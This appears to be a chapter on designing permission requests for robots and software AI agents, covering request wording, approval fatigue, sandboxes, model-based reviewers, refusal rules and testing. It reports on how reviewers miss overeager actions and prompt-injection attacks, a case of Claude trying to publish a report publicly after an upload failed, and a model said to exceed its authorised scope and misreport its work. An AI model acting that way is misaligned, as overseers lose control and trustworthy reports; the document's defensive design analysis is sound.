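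An open question lets the supervisor give information the robot's designers didn't anticipate, for example that a box came from a recalled batch. But the reply may be too vague to act on, such as "same as yesterday". The robot should turn any free-text answer into a specific action and ask the supervisor to confirm it before moving.

### Experiments on wording

Even a well-chosen question fails if the person doesn't know which object it is about. *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* (Tellex, Knepper and colleagues, 2014) addresses this problem for robots that need help. A program that follows spoken instructions works out what a sentence refers to. The paper reverses this process, using a model of how a listener would interpret each sentence to choose one the listener is likely to understand correctly. For example, a robot that needs a part says, "Please give me the white table leg that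 is on the black table."

Suppose there are three legs in the room: a white one on the table, a white one on the floor and a black one on the floor. A person who hears "give me the leg" has a one in three chance of picking the right one. "The white leg" raises this to one in two, and adding "on the black table" leaves only one option. Longer descriptions take longer to understand, so the robot should stop adding words once only one object fits.

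In a user study, people helped more effectively when they received these requests than when they received fixed ones. *Temporal Spatial Inverse Semantics for Robots Communicating with Humans* extended the method to sentences about where an object was earlier, which would help a supervisor who remembers the shelf before the robot moved things. For a remote agent, a box drawn around the object on the screen is often enough. The method for wording requests predicts whether someone will find the right object, but it doesn't predict whether they will judge that object correctly.

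Explanations are meant to help people judge a program's advice, but the results are mixed. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people classify reviews and answer law school admission questions with a program's advice. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that showing a program's confidence helped people judge when to trust it but didn't by itself improve their decisions.

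None of these people was supervising a robot, and they had more time than an agent with a car waiting. Still, a designer should be wary of including an argument for the proposed action in the request. The request should give the agent something to check, such as "part of the bus is hidden behind a van", rather than encourage agreement with "the signals are probably off because no stop arm is visible". It should include a confidence figure only if someone has calibrated it.

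### Why people approve the wrong thing

An agent who opens a request hasn't seen what happened before it. A driver who had followed the bus for a mile would know that it was collecting children, but Waymo's agents don't watch particular cars, and they return to a shared pool after each request. A replay of the ten seconds before the car stopped would show them some of what they missed, but it would take ten seconds to watch.

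People also tend to follow the machine's suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people think first, for example by having them decide before they saw the program's advice. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simple explanations, but people liked the most effective ones least. For the leaking box, the supervisor could mark the liquid as harmless, hazardous or unclear before seeing the robot's proposal. This extra step is worth it for a solvent leak but would be tiresome for every box with a crushed corner.

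Other people's behaviour can mislead in the same way. Four cars passed the Austin bus before the agent answered, and someone watching them might have assumed that the bus's signals were off. The NTSB hasn't said whether this played a part.

People miss things more often when those things are rare, which is known as the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

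The same could happen to a supervisor who receives 1,000 requests a month, of which ten deserve a no. At the rates in the luggage study, the supervisor would wrongly approve three of the ten. In the earlier loss calculation for the leaking box, a rise in wrong approvals from 7% to 30% would raise the lowest probability at which asking is worthwhile from about 0.84 to 0.95. The rates for robot requests will differ, but as any robot's proposals improve, fewer of them deserve a no, and its supervisor becomes more likely to miss each one that does. When people rarely need to say no, they are also more likely to approve out of habit, as they are with software prompts.

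Dropping questions whose answer is nearly always yes, suggested in the last section to reduce requests, also helps here. A site can also mix in test requests with known answers, as airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. If 90 tests whose correct answer is no were added to the 1,000 requests, the share of noes would rise from 1% to about 9%. At 30 seconds each, the tests would take 45 minutes of staff time a month. The modulation layer must ensure that a yes to a test doesn't release a real robot.

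### Asking at a natural break

A supervisor in the middle of another task may answer badly because part of their attention is still on that task. Researchers call the moment between two steps of a task a breakpoint. Iqbal and Bailey (2008), in *Effects of Intelligent Notification Management on Users and Their Tasks*, built a system that held notifications until it detected a breakpoint in people's computer work. People were less frustrated and reacted faster than when notifications arrived immediately.

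In Waymo's pool, requests arrive between tasks because an agent gets a new one only after finishing the last. A request could interrupt a warehouse supervisor who also packs orders in the middle of an order. Suppose each order takes 25 seconds to pack, the robot must have an answer within 90 seconds, and nearly all answers take less than 20. The system can then hold the request for up to 70 seconds, long enough for at least two breaks between orders. If no break comes in that time, the system interrupts anyway.

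Urgent requests can't wait for a break in the supervisor's work. A robot moving at full speed 12 m from the loading bay will reach it in less than 12 seconds, so it should either interrupt at once or slow down. The system should also take the picture shown with a request when the supervisor opens it, because if the request was delayed, a picture taken when the robot sent it would show an old scene.

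### Checking the answer

When an answer arrives, the modulation layer should first check who gave it. A login shows who a person is, but not whether they have authority over this particular action. Waymo gives each agent's account only the functions that agent has passed a test for, and the agents cannot access the system that enforces this. A warehouse could enforce the second column of its consent list the same way.

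Sometimes nobody on duty has the authority to give permission. A remote agent can tell the car that the bus's signals are off, but nobody at Waymo can authorise the car to pass while they are on, because Texas law forbids it. When the car sends a request about the bus, it should therefore ask for facts and never offer "pass anyway" as an option.

The second check compares the answer with the robot's own sensors. Suppose a car gives a 60% chance that the signals are on. Suppose also that agents wrongly answer "off" for 5% of buses with active signals, and rightly answer "off" for 98% of the others. After one "off", the chance that the signals are on is:

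(0.60 × 0.05) / (0.60 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.98) ≈ 7%

That is far too high for driving past children. If the car had started at 95%, the chance after the answer would still be 49%. The car should treat the answer as evidence to combine with its own estimate, and ask a second person when the two conflict.

| Car's first estimate that the signals are on | After one "off" | After a second, independent "off" |
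|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 49% | 5% |

The last column is correct only if the agents make mistakes independently, as with two supervisors approving a lift, so the second agent needs fresh evidence and shouldn't see the first agent's answer. In the bottom row, even two agents aren't enough, so the car should stay where it is.

These checks can be stricter for "go" than for "stay". A wrong "stay" only delays the car, whereas a wrong "go" could kill a child, so the car can accept "stay" from any agent at once and seek a second opinion only for "go". Similarly, any worker in the warehouse should be able to halt the lift, but only trained staff should be able to release it.

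An approval should specify the object and action it covers, as well as when it expires and the facts it depends on. For example, permission to pass one parked bus doesn't cover the bus behind it.

### The school bus request, rewritten

The request below is an illustration. It isn't Waymo's design, and the details of what the car detected are invented.

| Part | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
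| Proposed action | Drive past the stopped yellow bus on the opposite side of the road |
| Reason for doubt | The camera has detected red flashes, but it can't confirm a stop arm |
| Evidence | Live video of the bus with its outline marked, and a replay of the last ten seconds |
| Answer 1 | Lights flashing or a stop arm out: the car stays |
| Answer 2 | School bus with lights off and arms folded: the car may pass |
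| Answer 3 | Not a school bus: the car may pass |
| Answer 4 | I can't tell: the car stays and asks someone else |
| Limits on a release | This bus only, for ten seconds, cancelled by any red flash or any person near the bus |

If an agent chose answer 2 or 3 here, that answer would conflict with the red flashes. The car would stay where it is and send the same request to a second agent without showing them the first answer.

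Perhaps the car shouldn't have asked so soon. A bus that is picking up children usually leaves within a minute or two, and the car can then see for itself that the way is clear. An answer would have saved it little time, and a wrong one would have put children at risk. Asking becomes useful if the bus hasn't moved for several minutes, because the bus may be parked and the car could wait all day.

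### When the robot should refuse

Sometimes a person gives an instruction that the robot shouldn't follow. In *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues set out five conditions that an instruction should meet before a robot accepts it. If an instruction fails one of these conditions in the warehouse, the robot should give that condition as its reason for refusing.

| Condition | Instruction that fails it | Reason to give |
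|---|---|---|
| The robot knows how | Neutralise the spill | It has no procedure for this |
| It is physically able | Lift a 60 kg drum | The drum is too heavy for the arm |
| It can do it now | Fetch another carton | It must first put down the leaking box |
| Its role obliges it | A visiting driver asks it to load his van | Only warehouse staff can assign loading jobs |
| The action is permissible | Leave a pallet in front of the fire exit | The pallet would block the exit |

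Few people would object to the first three. Briggs and colleagues defend the fourth with the example of a contractor who asks a robot for one more floor plank. If the robot pulls a board off the neighbour's fence, it has followed the instruction but taken something the contractor had no right to give away.

A refusal should be plain. Briggs and colleagues cite evidence that asking for clarification of an improper instruction, instead of rejecting it, can badly influence the person who gave it and bystanders. If a robot is told to leave a pallet in front of a fire exit and asks which side it should go on, the question implies that blocking the exit is acceptable. They also warn against seeming to agree to an instruction and then not following it, which misleads people about what the robot will do. A better reply is "I can't leave the pallet there because it would block the fire exit. Bay 4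 is free."

Briggs and colleagues describe an experiment in which people told a small robot to knock down towers of soda cans, including one it had just built. The robot protested about that tower and acted more distressed each time, but gave in after three repeated requests. They take such studies as evidence that a robot's objections can dissuade people. A warehouse robot shouldn't give in to repeated requests, because repeating an instruction adds no new information.

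The robot should treat new facts differently, because it may have mistaken a cupboard for a fire exit, or the supervisor may know that someone is trapped and the pallet has to move at once. Briggs and colleagues regard a "no" as the usual way for a team to discover such misunderstandings. The robot should therefore let someone with the right authority correct its facts, subject to the same checks as any other answer. It should keep its limits on speed and contact whatever anyone says.

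## Permission requests in software agents

The warehouse that runs the picking robot also uses a software agent, a language model connected to tools for editing files, running commands, sending email and buying goods. The leaking box turned out to hold a solvent cleaner, and a manager asks the agent to withdraw that batch from sale. The agent has to search the stock records, update the web shop, write to 1,200 customers and order replacements. It can't collide with anyone, but it could send every customer a wrong message within seconds. Like the robot, it needs permission for some steps but not others.

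### From tool call to log

To send an email or delete a file, a language model writes a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool and gives details such as the recipient's address or the command to run. An ordinary program around the model reads the call and carries it out. This program is the natural place for the modulation layer because it can hold a call before carrying it out.

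In automatic mode, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code first sorts each tool call into one of three tiers, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Tools that only read or search run immediately, as do actions the user has put on an allow list. Edits inside the project folder also run immediately, because the user can review them with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of files. All other calls, including web requests and shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), go to a classifier.

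Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, requests permission mainly when a call would cross a boundary. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the calls that need approval, including network requests that the current policy blocks, edits outside the permitted folders and visits to a new website.

If a call needs a person's approval, the layer shows a prompt and waits. Codex users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session, according to OpenAI (2026) in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*. Sato's (2026) draft proposal, *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems*, which is not an agreed standard, would also let the person approve with constraints, redirect the agent, put off the decision or end the session. If one person can't be reached, the request would go to the next on an ordered list.

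Finally, the layer logs the call, the decision and the result. An ordinary security log might record that a file changed, but not what the user had asked the agent to do. OpenAI's logs include the user's instructions and each approval decision, so its security staff can tell an honest mistake from something that needs investigating.

### Approving every action

The simplest policy is to ask before every action that changes something. Claude Code started out this way, and its users approved 93% of the prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

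A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 commands in 100 are harmless, someone who reads every one will also approve 97. To measure attention, a researcher has to show people a command they should reject.

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous permission request, using 1,053 paid testers who thought they were taking part in a general coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of the planted commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

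The testers were working in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so developers might do better on their own projects. Part of the decline may also have arisen because people who click quickly get through more prompts, and so made up more of those still answering after 50. The result also favours an automatic mode that Anthropic sells, so an independent repeat would be valuable. Still, it fits the luggage experiment described earlier, in which volunteers missed far more tools when tools were rare. If the supervisor at the leaking box missed wrong lifts at the testers' rate, an answer would be worth at most about $2.27 under the loss calculation, less than half the cost of asking.

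Frequent prompts also lead people to turn off the safeguard, as machine operators do with guards that stop them too often. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks.

Sato's draft proposes detecting fatigue from how people answer. In an example with invented numbers, someone approves 40 purchases, and the time spent on each falls from 45 seconds to under 3. The system then blocks further approvals for 30 minutes. But a fast answer isn't always careless, because the fortieth purchase may be much like the first. A site could use answer times to decide when to insert a test request.

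### Allow lists and whole plans

An allow list removes prompts for actions that someone has judged safe in advance. It works well when the entries are narrow. OpenAI's own rules, for example, let Codex use a command that reads the status of the company's servers but can't change them. A rule that allows any Python program is far broader, since such a program can do almost anything the user can. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had a rule like this. Claude Code ignores such rules while its automatic mode is on.

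Even a narrow entry can cover both safe and harmful actions, because a command's effect depends on its target. The command that routinely uploads code to a team's private store would publish the code if aimed at a public one. Claude Code therefore checks whether the destination is public before the upload runs. Similarly, the warehouse's list would need the entry "email colleagues" rather than "send email".

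Another approach is to ask once about the whole plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The warehouse manager may not be able to read a shell command but can easily see that a plan to write to 1,200 customers leaves out the ones who have already returned the product. Reviewing a plan doesn't have to take longer than answering individual prompts, since forty prompts at five seconds each take 3 minutes and 20 seconds, which is enough time to read a plan properly.

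People may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't mean that they catch danger better in plans. Anthropic didn't plant dangerous plans to test this. A plan also can't cover what the agent discovers halfway through, such as a full disk. Magentic-UI, a research prototype that Microsoft released in 2025, therefore uses both kinds of approval. The user and the agent edit the plan together before work starts, and the agent asks again before sensitive actions.

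### Sandboxes

A sandbox is a closed environment in which an agent can work without asking permission because its mistakes do little harm. It resembles the fence around a traditional industrial arm, where the arm can move at full speed because nobody else is inside. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use of Claude Code.

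Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent change files only in its working folder and connect only to approved servers. The sandbox needs both limits because an agent that someone had tricked could use open network access to send private files elsewhere, or open file access to damage the rest of the computer. The operating system enforces the limits on each command the agent runs and on any programs that command starts.

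The sandbox doesn't protect what is inside it. Anthropic warns in its documentation that an agent with network access can still leak any data it can read, and that an agent with write access to a project can still change the project's code. Finer settings help with this. Claude Cowork, the company's agent for general office work, can open a folder as read-only, with full access, or with permission to write but not delete. With the last setting, the warehouse agent could add a report to the records folder but not delete last year's.

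A sandbox also doesn't determine whether an agent should be allowed to act outside it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI. About 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and need no approval, but the other 720 would each interrupt a person. The warehouse agent can search a copy of the order records inside a sandbox, but it has to act outside the sandbox to email customers.

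### A second model as reviewer

Both companies now let a second model review many of the remaining requests. In OpenAI's illustration, the reviewer approves 713 of the 720 actions and refuses seven. Codex finds a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stops to ask the user after the other three, which reduces the number of interruptions from 720 to 3. OpenAI puts the general reduction at roughly 200-fold and notes that the ratios depend on how the sandbox is set up.

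Claude Code's reviewer first runs a quick yes-or-no check on each action, which leans towards blocking. Only flagged actions go to a slower check, which reasons about them before deciding. Both checks see the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action. When Anthropic added the explanations and the tools' output, the reviewer did worse at catching actions that went too far. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, explanations also made people more likely to accept bad advice.

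The drawback is that the reviewer sometimes lacks facts. If the agent cancels order 4417 and the user never mentioned that number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found it in the records or made it up.

The companies measured their reviewers on different actions, so the columns below don't show which reviewer is better. An overeager action serves the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorised.

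| Measure | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable actions wrongly blocked | 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls | 0.9% of real requests that users had approved |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| Attempts to leak data or hijack the agent missed | 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 0.7% of synthetic hijacking attempts |

The 17% is the most informative figure in the table because it comes from real sessions, but it represents about nine of the 52 overeager actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. On the 10,000 real calls, the slower check reduced wrongly blocked actions from about 850 to 40, but it also let through about five of the overeager actions that the quick check had flagged.

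In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For instance, one user asked the agent to clean up some proposed code changes, and the reviewer accepted this as permission to overwrite the project's history. In the legal terms used earlier, it treated presumed consent as actual consent. An approved plan that lists each irreversible step would give the reviewer clearer evidence of consent.

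Anthropic wrote in the same post that automatic review was arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully. By August it had decided to make the mode the default on most plans, because its experiment suggested that few people read that carefully. The reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 89%, and the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that it wouldn't have stopped the other 11%.

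Adding a person would hardly have helped. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed, so together they would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. That is a refusal rate of about 5%, well below the testers' overall 13.6%, so people and the reviewer tended to miss the same commands.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in automatic mode. A model graded the severity, and "serious" means at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

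Prompt injection is a different danger, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 such attacks ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in automatic mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's reviewer. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with permission checks switched off, so the test shows very little about what a reviewer adds. OpenAI has since released a newer version of its reviewer.

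Both products stop an agent after repeated refusals. Claude Code hands control to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, it ends the process, which is its fallback state. A limit on how long a robot can go without making progress serves the same purpose.

### How often agents ask and people interrupt

Many experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared the number of interruptions per turn among users with different amounts of experience. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.

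| Measure | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which every action runs without approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

More interruptions suggest that experienced users are still watching, although these users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. Anthropic mentions both possibilities.

Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). A model grouped these reasons. The sessions were overwhelmingly about software, so the shares may differ for an agent that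 buys goods.

Interrupting an agent works best when harm builds up slowly or the user can reverse it. A programmer who sees the agent editing the wrong file can stop it and restore the old version. But an agent can delete a database before the user has finished reading the command. Supervision by interruption is an objection rule, so it fails when the user has no time to object, as a veto does when its window closes before anyone has seen the notice.

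An agent can also learn when to ask. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent, which browses websites and fills in forms for its user, to confirm before it buys something or sends an email. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked before 91.0% of the actions that called for confirmation, though OpenAI thinks faults in the test made this figure too low. The agent asked before all financial transactions and changes to access permissions, and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

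On sensitive sites such as online banks, the product added a "watch mode", which paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or moved to another page. A veto window, by contrast, lets the agent continue if the user does nothing.

### What replaces slowing down

A software agent can usually wait for permission with little harm because nothing is moving. It can leave an email unsent for an hour without draining a battery or blocking an aisle, and it can work on other parts of the task in the meantime. A ten-minute reply would be too slow for most robot requests but may be fast enough for an agent.

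If the agent stops halfway through moving records from one database to another, however, the web shop may show wrong prices until the agent resumes. The agent should therefore ask before it starts such a change, or at a point where both databases agree. Answers can also go out of date, as they do for robots. If the manager approves an email to 1,200 customers and 40 more orders arrive before the agent sends it, the layer has to check the list again.

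Running commands more slowly does little to make them safer. A robot at quarter speed carries less energy, but a slow deletion removes just as many files unless someone stops it in time. Designers have to reduce the size of a mistake in other ways:

| Method | What the agent does | At the warehouse | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry run | Reports what a command would change without changing it | Lists the 14 products it would hide | The data changes before the real run |
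| Draft | Prepares the result but doesn't send or publish it | Saves the customer email unsent | Someone approves it without reading it |
| Spending limit | Buys freely up to a fixed amount | Orders up to $200 of packaging a day | Many small wrong purchases stay under the limit |
| Staged release | Acts on a few cases first, then on the rest | Emails 20 customers, then waits an hour | The first 20 don't include the unusual cases |

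Suppose the email states the wrong refund, and each copy costs $4 of staff time to correct. Sending all 1,200 at once would cost $4,800. Sending 20 first and waiting would reduce that to $80 if one of those customers reports the error. The wait can be shorter if the first 20 recipients include someone from the warehouse who reads the message as soon as it arrives.

An agent needs a limit on its total spending as well as on each purchase. An agent that can spend $50 at a time without asking could make 100 purchases and spend $5,000. The program that makes the payments should track the total, because an agent that restarts may have no record of what it has already spent.

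Software agents can also undo many of their actions, which robots mostly cannot. In Anthropic's study of how customers use its models, only 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that makes 10,000 calls a day would still take 80 irreversible actions daily. An agent cannot take back an email once a customer has read it, for example. Deleting a backup is worse than deleting most other files, because backups make other deletions reversible.

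Whether an action can be undone often depends on the situation. Discarding changes to a file does no lasting harm if the user has saved a copy, but can destroy a day's work if not. Claude Code's reviewer therefore checks for unsaved work before deciding whether to allow a command that would discard it. The warehouse's layer should make a similar check before treating a change to the stock records as reversible.

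### One task, sorted

The table below sorts the actions in the warehouse agent's task into those it can take freely, those the layer limits, those that need approval, and those the layer refuses. The details are invented.

| Step | Response | What the layer does |
|---|---|---|
| Search the stock records for the batch number | Proceed | Gives the agent read-only access |
| Write a program that lists the affected orders | Proceed | Runs it in a sandbox on a copy of the records |
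| Take the product off the web shop | Limit | Lets the agent hide the page but not delete it |
| Order replacement packaging | Limit | Allows known suppliers only, up to $200 a day in total |
| Email 1,200 customers | Ask | Shows the manager the draft and the number of recipients, then sends 20 first |
| Refund all the affected orders | Ask | Sends the request to the finance staff, with the total |
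| Delete old backups because the disk is full | Refuse | Gives the agent's account no right to delete backups |
| Put the customer list on a public website for the supplier | Refuse | Blocks the connection |

The agent can hide the leaking product without approval because staff can restore the page in a minute, and leaving the product on sale could hurt someone. The agent asks the finance staff to approve the refunds because the manager who set the task may not have the authority to do so.

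An agent might try either of the two refused steps to finish the job. A full disk prevents it from saving its report, and the supplier needs to know which orders were affected. Anthropic describes a similar case among its own staff, in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The reviewer blocked this and asked the user what to do.

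After a refusal, the agent should report the obstacle and carry on with the other steps. Someone responsible for the backups can then make room on the disk. If the agent instead asked the manager for permission to delete the backups, it would rely on a person who may not know what they contain.

### Enforcing the boundary outside the model

A permission prompt protects the user only if the action can't happen without the user's answer. If the agent itself decides when to ask, it won't ask about an action it wrongly considers harmless, and the user gets no chance to refuse. The 91.0% figure for ChatGPT agent measures how often the model asked, so the remaining actions would have gone ahead unless another safeguard blocked them.

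*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to do without checking back. In some tests it also failed to report accurately what it had done. The release had been planned for October 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation or on telling users about its work.

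Earlier in September, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra, which it did release, was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. So a newer model can be better or worse at this than the one it replaces. A site that relies on the model's own restraint must retest it with every update, while a limit in the operating system stays in force when the model changes.

Because an agent can report its own actions inaccurately, the program that carries out the tool calls should write the log, since it can record each call as it runs. For the same reason, the agent shouldn't be able to edit its own permission settings. In OpenAI's Codex, administrators set requirements that users can't override, which also prevents a tired user from switching off the sandbox.

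A second model outside the agent will still sometimes be wrong. Trębacz and colleagues write that their reviewer doesn't guarantee security and isn't meant to catch a model that hides its intentions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* argues that defences based on models change what an agent tends to do, while limits on its environment determine what it can do. For example, an agent can't leak a password that never enters its sandbox, even if it tries.

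Even a well-enforced boundary can be bypassed if a person can approve exceptions. Anthropic thinks programmers can reasonably judge a shell command, but most office workers can't and shouldn't have to. When approval takes expertise the typical user lacks, it recommends a fixed limit set by an administrator instead of a prompt. The warehouse manager is a good person to ask about an email to customers, but if the agent requests permission to run a command outside its sandbox, the layer should send the request to the site's technical staff or refuse it.

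## Testing the rules before and after deployment

A modulation layer for a robot arm or a software agent depends on many numbers that people choose, such as loss estimates, confidence cutoffs, deadlines and expiry times. The whole system can work badly even when each number looks reasonable, so a team has to test the robots, supervisors and network together, and keep checking them after deployment.

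### Seven measures to read together

The most serious failure is a harmful action that the robot takes without asking. A needless request is one the robot sends when its own choice was right and didn't need permission. Wrong approvals and wrong refusals show how well supervisors answer, and the 95th-percentile response time is the time within which 95% of requests get a usable answer. Time spent standing still and task success show how much the caution interferes with the robot's work. A team can improve any of these measures by making another worse.

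| Measure | An easy way to improve it | What gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions taken without asking | Ask before every lift | Needless requests |
| Needless requests | Ask only when the robot is very unsure | Harmful actions taken without asking |
| Wrong approvals | Tell supervisors to refuse when in doubt | Wrong refusals |
| Wrong refusals | Tell supervisors to approve when in doubt | Wrong approvals |
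| 95th-percentile response time | Set supervisors a ten-second target | Wrong approvals |
| Time spent standing | Let the robot act if nobody answers | Harmful actions without permission |
| Task success | Lift doubtful boxes instead of leaving them | Harmful actions taken without asking |

Suppose the warehouse robots propose 10,000 lifts, of which 100 are wrong. Under the old rule, they ask about 1,000 lifts, including 90 of the wrong ones, and supervisors approve 10% of those wrong lifts. In total, 19 wrong lifts go ahead, ten without a question and nine with approval. A new rule makes the robots ask about 3,000 lifts, including 98 of the wrong ones. Only two wrong lifts now go ahead without a question, 80% fewer than before. But wrong lifts have fallen from 9% of requests to about 3%, and people miss rare cases more often. If supervisors now approve 20% of the wrong lifts they see, about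 20 go ahead with approval, and the total rises to about 22.

Some of these measures are easy to get wrong. If 10 of 100 requests never get an answer and the team leaves them out, the 95th percentile response time might be 20 seconds, even though more than 5% of requests were still waiting at the deadline. Wrong refusals are hard to count because the robot never carries out the action, so nobody sees that it would have gone well. Someone has to check the shelf later to see whether the refused box was really leaking.

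### Replaying logged cases

The easiest test is to run the new rules on recordings from earlier shifts and list every case in which the robot would now respond differently. A reviewer looks first at cases where the robot asked under the old rules but would act under the new ones. Companies already have recordings and simulations that they can use to test software this way. Waymo trains its remote agents on playback of real events, and May Mobility builds a simulation of any session that its reviewers think an agent could have handled better.

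Replaying a recording through the new version shows which decisions have become worse, but not what would have happened next. If the robot stopped in the recording but the new version would have driven on, the later images don't show what the robot would have seen. The recording also doesn't include a supervisor's answer to any request the robot didn't make at the time.

### Simulating people who answer late or wrongly

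A simulation can continue past the changed decision. Several studies described earlier used simulated people who answered at once and never made mistakes, which hides the faults that matter most here. A better simulation draws response times from those measured at the site, including the slowest, and has the simulated people give wrong answers at a realistic rate.

Two extreme supervisors are worth adding to the tests. With one who never answers, testers can see whether every request ends in a fallback state that stays safe for long enough. A second supervisor who approves every request shows how much harm the rest of the modulation layer prevents without a person's help. If the robot then drives into an occupied loading bay, the layer lacks a check that should not depend on the supervisor.

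Testing with a simulated supervisor finds faults in timers, expiry rules and fallback states, but it can't show why people make mistakes. A simulated supervisor that is wrong 10% of the time usually errs at random, whereas real supervisors tend to make the same mistake about the same blurred picture.

### Trials with supervisors who have other work

People who only wait for requests answer faster than they would at work. A trial should therefore give them a second task, as the CSIRO trial with the exploring robot did. In the warehouse, they could pack orders. The team should measure the packing too, because needless requests can make it slower or less accurate.

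The team measures wrong approvals by planting requests that supervisors should refuse. It needs many of them, because even 100 give only a rough estimate. If supervisors wrongly approve 10 of 100 planted requests, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 18%, and the range is wider if a few careless supervisors gave most of the wrong approvals.

A trial like this reveals confusing wording, missing evidence and requests that arrive at bad moments, but not habits that take months to form. Most trials last an hour or two, and participants know someone is watching.

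### Cutting the network

The next test cuts the connection at different moments: before the request leaves the robot, while the request is in the queue, after the supervisor approves it but before the answer arrives, and halfway through the lift. Each break should last two seconds in one run and ten minutes in another. An approval may still be valid after two seconds, but the robot should reject it after ten minutes. A robot that lifts the box as soon as the network returns from the longer break has a serious fault.

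The team should also test with a poor connection, in which video freezes but commands still get through. Tesla says its system checks connection quality and vehicle health before it accepts a remote command. A site could test such a check by degrading the signal in small steps. These tests can't reveal a shortage of supervisors like the one in the San Francisco power cut.

### Making most of the fleet ask at once

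In a surge test, the team makes 300 of the 400 robots send a request within a minute. Most of the robots can be simulated, but the supervisors, their screens and the emergency phone line should be real. The team should also repeat the test with one control room closed, since a power cut could affect supervisors as well as robots.

The team should write down what counts as a pass before the test starts. For example, no robot may stand in an aisle for more than two minutes, urgent requests must reach a supervisor within ten seconds, and someone must answer the emergency line while the queue is full. The test reveals badly ranked requests, alarms that sound too late and robots that keep asking when they should withdraw. It can't reveal a shared cause that nobody thought of, and staff who know a test is coming will respond faster than on an ordinary evening.

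Replays and simulations require few resources, so the team can run them with every software update. The team should repeat the trial with supervisors when their screens or duties change, and repeat the surge test before adding robots.

### How little a clean record proves

If the robots pass 300 independent trials without a failure, this shows with 95% confidence only that their true failure rate is below about 1%. With a failure rate of *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *p* is 1% and *n* is 300. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of this limit.

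| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is probably below | Failures this would allow at 2,000 lifts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 200 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 20 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every five days |

One failure in 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%. If the team then fixes the fault, it has to restart the count from zero to claim a clean record, because the earlier trials tested different software.

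The trials also have to be independent and resemble the real work. If the robot lifts the same box from the same shelf 300 times under the same lights, the team learns very little about how it will perform in the rest of the warehouse. The team would learn more by testing it on 300 different boxes, chosen at random from the stock, at different times of day.

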